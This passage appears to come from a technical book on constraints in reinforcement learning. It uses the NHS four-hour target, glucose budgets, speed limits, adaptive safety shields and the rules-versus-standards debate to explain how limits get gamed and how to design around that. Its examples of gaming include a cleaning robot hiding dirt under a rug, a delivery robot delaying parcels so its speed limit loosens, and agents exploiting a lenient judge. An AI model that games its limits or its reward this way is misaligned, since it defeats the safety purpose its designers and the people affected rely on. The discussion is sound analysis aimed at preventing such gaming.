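A hospital can improve its score on the four-hour limit by moving a patient from the emergency department to a ward corridor, because admission stops the clock even though the patient is still waiting for a bed. The National Audit Office's *Managing the flow of patients through hospital from A&E* (2026) reports that NHS England first published figures on corridor care in June 2026. On an average day in May, 2,241 patients were waiting in emergency department corridors and another 669 in ward corridors. The figures don't show how often hospitals move patients to improve the score.

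### A crude limit that seems to have worked

The evidence so far suggests that England's four-hour limit on emergency department waits should have failed. It ignores how long patients wait beyond four hours, and hospitals clearly responded to the number. *The four-hour NHS waiting time target saves lives* (Institute for Fiscal Studies, 2020) shows that between 2011 and 2013, more than 10% of patients left the emergency department in the last ten minutes before the limit.

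Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2023), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, used this spike to measure the effects of the policy. They estimated the pattern of waiting times without the target, a smooth curve with no spike, and compared it with the actual pattern. The target shortened the stay of affected patients by 21 minutes, and doctors treated them more intensively and admitted more of them. The Institute for Fiscal Studies puts the rise in admissions at about 12% and the extra cost at £95 per patient, or 5%. Many of the additional patients admitted had minor problems and then received little expensive treatment. Hospitals plausibly admitted them only to meet the target.

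Yet Gruber and colleagues found that mortality fell by 14%. The Institute for Fiscal Studies, describing an earlier version of the research, reports that the share of patients who died within a year fell from 9% to 8.7%, a drop of only about 3%. The larger figure probably covers a shorter period after the visit. The institute estimates that the target prevented around 15,000 deaths in 2012–13.

Faster care seems to be the reason. Deaths fell most where waits fell most, and the size of the fall was unrelated to the number of extra admissions. The largest improvements were among patients with sepsis, strokes and other conditions where delay is dangerous, while several cancers showed no improvement. Hospitals gamed the limit in some cases, but they could not get most patients out within four hours without treating many of them sooner. The cleaning robot, by contrast, could satisfy its sensor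 with a rug, without cleaning anything.

The estimate depends on the smooth curve being right, and it uses data from years when most hospitals met the target. The National Audit Office reports that only 74.9% of patients left within four hours in 2025–26. In the major departments, which treat the most urgent cases, the figure was 60.9%, against about 97% in centres for minor injuries. Two million more visits to minor-injury centres would raise the national figure to about 76.4%, even if no seriously ill patient were treated sooner.

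NHS England has also tied most of its recent interim targets to March. The Royal College of Emergency Medicine, in *Minor, incentive-driven improvements in A&E performance 'no cause for celebration'* (2026), says a payment scheme for March 2025 brought an improvement that month and a dip in April, even though fewer patients came then. A target applied this way may no longer save as many lives as it did in 2012.

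### Remedies

**Graded costs** suit harm that grows smoothly. If the cost were the number of hours past four, hospitals would have a reason to shorten a twelve-hour wait. An excess cost similarly gives an agent a reason to keep lows shallow. A designer who doesn't want the agent to use up the budget can also keep a small penalty on cost within it, unless reducing cost further would add no safety. Neither change would help with the cleaning robot, because its sensor can't detect what is under rugs.

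Using several limits can block the easy ways for an agent to meet one limit by shifting harm elsewhere. In the data-centre task that Pan and colleagues built, the reward covers energy use, operating cost and carbon emissions. All three improve if the servers do less work, and so does the temperature. A separate cost constraint on unfinished work stops the agent from improving these measures by leaving work undone. Likewise, the glucose panel's budgets for time above 180 and 250 mg/dL stop an agent from avoiding lows by keeping glucose high.

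An extra limit does little if it is set too loosely. In 2025, NHS England set its first numerical target for very long waits: no more than 10% of stays should last twelve hours or more. It met the target in 2025–26, when the share was about 10%, up from 3% before the pandemic. The National Audit Office estimates that about 1.7 million patients waited that long in 2025.

More precise limits can also be easier to game. In 2020, officials were considering replacing the four-hour target with measures of the time to a first assessment, the time to treatment for severe cases, the average wait and the use of same-day care. The Institute for Fiscal Studies warned that doctors often don't know who is severely ill when patients arrive, and that hospitals might adjust diagnoses to suit the targets. The four-hour target covers everyone, so it protects a patient whose sepsis nobody has yet diagnosed.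 Ministers later dropped the new measures in favour of the four-hour standard and a count of twelve-hour waits, according to HSJ's *Ministers ditch NHS England's A&E target review*.

**Auditing outcomes** means measuring the harm the limit is meant to prevent. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises engineers to log real task metrics separately from the training reward. For an insulin controller, these might include emergency visits and seizures as well as glucose. Gruber and colleagues did much the same for hospitals by examining deaths. Without their study, the spike at four hours would have looked like proof that the target had failed. The National Audit Office wants NHS England to measure patient outcomes routinely because it has no national data on how well patients progress through hospital.

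An audit can catch a failure that nobody listed in advance, which the other remedies cannot do reliably. It is slow when the harm is rare. The audited measure also has to stay out of training, because if a designer adds it to the cost function, the agent will start to optimise it too, and the designer will need another independent check.

If an audit finds that patients who spend 3% of the day below 70 still end up in hospital, the budget should be lowered. But institutions also revise limits because they can't meet them. The official standard for emergency departments is still 95% within four hours, but NHS England asked for 76% by March 2024 and 78% by March 2025, and now wants 85% by 2028–29. The National Audit Office describes these interim targets as "lower, more achievable", and it cites no new evidence that longer waits are safe. An engineer who raises a budget because training keeps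 failing is making the same kind of change, and should give that reason wherever the new number appears.

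## Limits that depend on context

The budget of 4% of the day below 70 mg/dL suits most adults with diabetes, but the panel that chose it set other numbers for pregnancy and for older or high-risk patients. A speed limit can likewise be too high in fog or too low for a driver rushing someone to hospital. A designer can often handle such cases by making the cost or the budget depend on the circumstances, but only if people can say in advance which circumstances matter and what each one should change. Several recent methods adjust limits automatically, but each removes only part of the work of specifying this.

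### One limit for different patients

Battelino and colleagues give these targets for continuous glucose monitoring:

| | Most adults | Older or high-risk | Pregnancy, type 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low glucose | below 70 mg/dL, under 4% | below 70 mg/dL, under 1% | below 63 mg/dL, under 4% |
| Severe low | below 54, under 1% | no separate figure | below 54, under 1% |
| In range | 70 to 180, over 70% | 70 to 180, over 50% | 63 to 140, over 70% |
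| High | above 180, under 25% | no figure | above 140, under 25% |
| Very high | above 250, under 5% | above 250, under 10% | no figure |

For older and high-risk patients, the panel kept the same glucose limit but cut the budget from 11.52 low readings a day to 2.88. These patients are more prone to low glucose, so the panel accepted more high glucose in exchange for fewer lows.

For pregnancy, the panel kept the same budget but lowered the limits, because pregnant women naturally have lower glucose. A controller with the standard limits would count 65 mg/dL as a breach, although that is within range in pregnancy, and would leave the patient at 170 mg/dL, which is too high. In the studies the panel cites, women with 5 to 7 percentage points more time in range later in pregnancy had fewer oversized babies and fewer newborns in intensive care.

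Speed limits also need exceptions, some stricter than the posted limit and some looser. German and French law caps speed at 50 km/h when visibility falls below 50 metres, even where the posted limit is higher. British law exempts police, fire and ambulance vehicles when keeping to the limit would hinder their work.

### Putting the context into the state

Cost constraints can represent limits that depend on context. The state can include whether a patient is pregnant or how far a driver can see, and the cost function can look up the right limit. A constrained Markov decision process allows this, and limits that vary from step to step are already a recognised type of constraint.

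Budgets can vary too, but each context needs its own constraint:

> average cost in context k ≤ d(k), for every k

A designer might try to merge these limits by dividing each patient's cost by that patient's budget and requiring an average of at most 1. If every patient spends 3% of the day below 70, ordinary patients use 0.75 of their 4% budget and high-risk patients use three times their 1% budget. If one patient in ten is high-risk, the average is 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.975, which satisfies the merged constraint even though every high-risk patient is over budget.

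With a Lagrangian method, each group's constraint has its own multiplier, and small groups provide little data for updating theirs. If 1% of training episodes involve pregnant patients, a batch of 20 episodes has an 82% chance of containing none, and so no data for updating that group's multiplier. In a simulator, the designer can fix this by sampling the groups equally. A policy that takes its budget as an input could then serve all of them.

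### What this answer needs

Making the limit depend on context requires four things:

- The controller, or the person who sets it up, can observe the context.
- People know beforehand how the context should change the limit.
- They can list the exceptions.
- Somebody has the authority to set them.

**Observing the context** is easy when a sensor can measure it, as when a car measures visibility in fog. A glucose reading doesn't show whether a patient is pregnant, so somebody has to enter that information. *The use of technology in diabetes in pregnancy*, an Italian position statement, tells clinicians to set pregnancy-specific thresholds in each device's software; until they do, the device's reports use the wrong limits for pregnancy.

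Frailty is harder to observe because it develops gradually and no single measurement can establish it. The 2019 panel grouped frail and non-frail older patients together. *Ageing well with diabetes*, a review, reports that Trawley and colleagues found the 50% target for time in range too low for non-frail older adults with real-time monitors. *How to take action beyond ambulatory glucose profile*, from a Latin American panel, gives the same figures specifically for frail older adults. A controller that receives only a patient's age can't apply different limits to frail and non-frail patients.

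**Knowing the effect** is a matter of physics in the case of fog. A driver can stop within the visible distance if

> v × t + v² / (2a) ≤ visibility

where v is the speed, t the reaction time and a the braking deceleration. With a one-second reaction and braking at 7 m/s², a car at 100 km/h needs about 83 metres to stop, and one at 50 km/h needs about 28. The legal limit of 50 km/h therefore leaves a margin for slow reactions or a wet road.

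Medicine often lacks such a formula. For pregnant women with type 2 diabetes, the context is easy to identify, but the right budget is not yet known. The 2019 panel gave the glucose levels but no percentages of time for them, because it had too little evidence. *Technology advances in diabetes pregnancy* argues that the 70% target for type 1 is unlikely to suit these women, who start pregnancy with more time in range than women with type 1. It suggests 85 to 90%, or a narrower range of 63 to 120 mg/dL.

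Listing the exceptions to a speed limit works for fog, ice and school hours, but not for emergencies. Even the British exemption doesn't list emergencies. It leaves the driver to judge whether the limit would hinder the emergency service, and it covers only the services it names, so a parent driving a child who can't breathe isn't exempt.

Exceptions also combine. The panel's tables have no column for a pregnant woman who is also at high risk because she can't feel when her blood sugar is getting low. Her doctor might choose 63 mg/dL with a 1% budget, but would be inferring those numbers. Ten yes-or-no circumstances give 1,024 combinations, most of which no panel will ever discuss.

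It is clear who has authority over glucose limits, because the panel set defaults and asked doctors to adapt them to each patient. Authority becomes a problem when the agent can influence the context that determines its limit, because the agent then partly sets that limit itself. Suppose a delivery robot may go faster when a parcel is urgent. If speed earns reward, training will favour leaving parcels until they become urgent. An insulin controller can't affect whether its patient is pregnant, so changing the glucose limit for pregnancy is much safer to automate.

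### Limits that adjust to traffic

Three papers by one researcher automate the adjustment for simulated cars. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, converts the budget for an episode into a limit for the next step:

> step limit = (remaining budget / remaining steps) × context factor

The context factor is at most 1 and shrinks in dense or fast-changing traffic. A shield replaces any action whose estimated cost is above the limit. With a budget of 10 for 100 steps, the limit for the first step is 0.1, or 0.05 if heavy traffic halves it. The total cost can't exceed the budget if the cost estimates are right and some available action always meets the limit.

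An agent that keeps to the limit never uses more than an equal share of the remaining budget, so the share left for each later step stays the same or grows. This contradicts Tomashevskiy's description of the limit as tightening while the budget runs down. If the agent uses none of the budget in the first 50 steps, the limit doubles to 0.2. The limit can tighten only if traffic gets heavier or the shield fails to prevent a breach.

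This does little harm when the cost is graded, like the closeness to other cars used here, but it would give strange results with an indicator cost. The glucose budget is 11.52 a day and each low reading has a cost of 1, so the shield would block every low reading until eleven readings remained in the day, then allow all eleven to be low. The patient could spend the last 55 minutes of each day below 70.

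In four driving tasks, the shield cut the average collision rate from 8.2% to 0.7%. The experiment compared the shielded agent only with the same agent without a shield, so it doesn't show that an adaptive limit is better than a fixed one. It is also a weak test of changing conditions, because in two tasks the unshielded agent crashed less in the most changeable traffic than in steady traffic.

*Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning under Nonstationarity via Adaptive Safety Constraints* (Tomashevskiy, 2026) includes the missing comparison. Its system, LILAC+, also forecasts the context and adjusts limits on following distance, time to collision and closing speed. If it forecasts that traffic will change faster than the agent has recently handled, it tightens the limits further. The table shows the results for merging onto a motorway in strongly changing traffic.

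| Limits | Violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | 165.10 | 177.56 |
| Fixed | 4.76 | 119.48 |
| Adaptive | 1.55 | 109.70 |

Fixed limits removed 97% of the violations. Adaptive limits removed two-thirds of the remainder and lowered the reward by a further 8%. A stricter fixed limit might also have reduced violations with a similar loss of reward, but the experiment doesn't include one. LILAC+ also reads traffic density, driver aggressiveness and sensor noise from the simulator, so it still needs someone to supply the context.

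Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Proactive Context-Forecasted Safety Constraints for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, drops that requirement. A network infers the hidden context from the first steps of each episode, and a second one forecasts how it will change. A third predicts a pessimistic value for the future gap to other cars, and a filter rejects manoeuvres that would make the gap too small. In the merging task, with a 30% chance that the context changes between episodes, the parts contributed as follows:

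| Limits | Collision rate | Final reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.52% | 10.47 |
| Fixed | 6.72% | 9.89 |
| Adjusted to inferred context | 2.74% | 10.91 |
| With forecasts | 2.03% | 10.51 |
| With forecasts and a margin for their errors | 0.21% | 11.73 |

Limits that followed the context led to fewer collisions and a higher reward than the fixed limit, which was probably too strict in light traffic and too loose in heavy traffic. Forecasting alone helped only a little, but allowing for forecast errors removed nine-tenths of the remaining collisions. The exact size of the gain is uncertain because the paper's detailed results for merging average 0.34% with the full method, while its summary gives 1.88%.

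This system learns both the context and its effect on safety from data. It still needs contexts that follow a pattern, and a person has to define a fixed purpose, which here is to keep a gap that grows with speed. In the other two systems, the context can only tighten the budget's limit, so they could slow a car in fog but could not let an ambulance go faster.

### Inferring limits from people's choices

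Experts who can't write down all the exceptions may still be able to demonstrate them. *Inverse constraint learning* infers a constraint from recordings of safe behaviour. The program trains an agent to earn as much reward as it can, finds the states that this agent visits and the experts avoid, marks them as forbidden, and repeats. If a driver could have saved time by driving between two trees and never did, the program infers that the gap is off limits.

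*Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) shows that the program learns the set of states from which hitting a tree is inevitable, which is larger than the set of places where trees stand. An expert who never crashes never enters any of these states, so the recordings don't show which of them contain a tree.

The larger set depends on the vehicle. A truck that brakes at 4 m/s² needs 50 metres to stop from 20 m/s, and a car that brakes at 8 m/s² needs 25. A constraint learned from truck drivers would keep the car out of 25 metres of road it could safely use. It could also leave a different vehicle with no feasible policy. Transferring a constraint from a very agile vehicle to a sluggish one is safer, because the learned set is little more than the obstacle itself, and an agent trained on the sluggish vehicle can learn when to brake.

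In a test with about 200 driving tasks around a circular obstacle, the learned constraints roughly matched the sets that Qadri and colleagues computed directly. The set was larger for the less agile car. Errors occurred where the recordings were sparse.

Nobody has to state the limit or list its exceptions, but the recordings must include examples of both. Ice, like a heavy load, lengthens a car's braking distance, so recordings of drivers on dry roads don't show how early to brake on ice. The proof also assumes that experts sometimes visit every safe state. The program treats actions the experts never had reason to take as forbidden, so if none of them drove to hospital in an emergency, it will forbid doing so.

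People can also judge behaviour that nobody wants to demonstrate. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, Li, Ruan and Geng (2026) learn the cost and the budget together from judgements of which of two recorded runs is safer and whether each run is safe. They use the formulas from Safe RLHF, with a cost of 0 at the border between safe and unsafe.

Li and colleagues argue that costs learned this way are too evenly spread around the border. Real costs have a long upper tail, since a robot that hits one obstacle often hits more. The learned average is then too low, and the agent overspends. Their remedy is to shift the border for unsafe runs by a margin δ:

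> P(the label is "unsafe") = σ(C − δ)

With δ = 1, an unsafe run with a cost of 0.5 gets a 38% predicted probability of being unsafe instead of 62%. The larger error makes training increase the run's cost more.

On a navigation task with a true budget of 20, agents trained on the standard learned cost averaged a cost of 27.0, and agents trained with the margin averaged 18.5. Returns were similar, at 24.3 and 23.4. The new method was within budget on average in all six robot tasks. However, a margin of 2 made the agents too cautious, so the designer has to tune the margin.

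This method could handle an unforeseen emergency, because a rater can mark a speeding ambulance's run as safe even if nobody wrote an exception for it. But the rater and the cost model both need information showing why the ambulance was speeding. The method also gives the labellers authority to set the limits. Li and colleagues assume that the labels contain no errors or inconsistencies, but the crowdworkers for Safe RLHF often disagreed.

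### Limits in plain language

A simpler way to add an exception is to tell the agent about it. Lou, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built an early version of this in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Free-form Natural Language Constraints and Pre-Trained Language Models*. GPT-3.5 condensed a written constraint, and a smaller language model converted the condensed constraint and a description of the agent's situation into two lists of numbers representing their meanings. If the lists were similar enough, the program recorded a cost of 1.

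In a grid world with lava, water and grass, this method detected 98% of violations, and about 10% of its alarms were false. The agents learned to avoid whichever hazard was named in the text, without anyone having to program a cost function for each one. On a harder map, the agents averaged 3.2 violations per episode, or 6.8 without the shortening step.

Similarity of meaning is a poor way to check whether an agent has broken a numeric limit. "Driving at 49 in fog" and "driving at 51 in fog" mean almost the same thing, but only the second breaks a limit of 50. Current language models could compare the speed with the limit directly. When Lou and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 whether the agent had broken the rule, GPT-4 got better results, though their own method beat both.

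A user can state a new exception in a sentence, as long as the description of the situation mentions the relevant facts. In this system, the constraint stays fixed throughout each episode, and the designer still sets the budget by hand. Someone also has to think of the exception, unless the sentence is as general as "drive at a speed that suits the conditions".

### Rules and standards

Lawyers call an instruction like that a *standard*, and "do not exceed 50 km/h" a *rule*. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Louis Kaplow (1992) distinguishes the two by timing. Lawmakers decide what a rule permits before anyone acts, while a court decides afterwards what a standard required. A rule takes more work to write than a standard but less to apply, so rules are more worthwhile for situations that come up often.

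Suppose a panel spends 1,000 hours on a glucose rule, and a doctor would need ten minutes to judge each case. The rule saves time after 6,000 cases. An insulin controller makes 288 decisions a day, so one patient reaches that number in three weeks. Writing an exception that arises once in a decade may take more time than it ever saves. Kaplow also points out that rules can be complex. For example, a detailed table of limits by visibility and road surface is still a rule.

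*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares a reward function to a contract. Contracts have gaps because people can't foresee everything, each extra clause takes effort, and courts can't verify some of the facts that matter. Courts and social norms fill these gaps. A robot rewarded only for carrying boxes across a room will knock over a vase in its path, whereas a worker paid to do the same job will walk around it even though the contract doesn't include a rule about vases.

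A cost function that penalizes breaking vases covers that harm but not others the designer left out. A glucose constraint, for example, doesn't account for whether the patient is about to drive, when even a brief low could kill. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that AI systems need some way to draw on the norms people use to fill gaps in their contracts. A language model that applies a written standard is one candidate, if its judgement is good enough.

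### When a rigid limit is better

In *Playing by the Rules*, Frederick Schauer (1991) accepts that rules give wrong answers in some cases. A restaurant that bans dogs to protect its customers from annoyance also turns away dogs that annoy nobody. But if the staff ignore the ban whenever they think it fails its purpose, the ban no longer constrains them. Schauer defends rules mainly for decision-makers who would often judge badly, since they may make fewer mistakes by following an imperfect rule than by trying to improve on it.

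A short calculation shows when this holds. Let q be the share of cases in which exceeding the limit is right. L is the loss from keeping to it in such a case, and H is the harm from exceeding it wrongly. The judge allows a share a of the wrong exceptions and refuses a share b of the right ones. Judgement does better than a rigid limit if

> q (1 − b) L > (1 − q) a H

Suppose exceptions are right in 1% of cases, L equals H, a is 5% and b is 10%. The judge is right about 95% of the time, but the left side is 0.009 and the right side is 0.0495, so the wrong exceptions do more than five times as much harm as the right ones prevent. To do better than the rigid limit, the judge would need a to be below 0.9%. If keeping to the limit in a real emergency were ten times as bad as exceeding it wrongly, the same judge would do better than the rigid limit.

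Manipulation raises a. Once drivers learn that the word "emergency" lifts the limit, more of them will use it, so an error rate measured beforehand no longer applies. Training can also raise a for an automated judge by favouring behaviour that the judge mistakenly allows.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which the company published in January 2026 and uses in training, mixes the two approaches. Most of it explains reasons and relies on the model's judgement, but a few firm rules cover especially high-stakes cases, such as help with weapons that could cause mass casualties. Firm rules suit these cases because good exceptions are rare, the harm is enormous and people will try to argue their way past the rule. The constitution also generally ranks human oversight above the model's ethical judgement, because current models may be mistaken or have flawed values.

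The firm rules restrict only the model's own actions, so the model can always satisfy all of them by refusing. Controllers of physical systems rarely have an option like that. An insulin pump can also harm the patient by withholding a dose, and a car that stops on a foggy motorway can be hit from behind.
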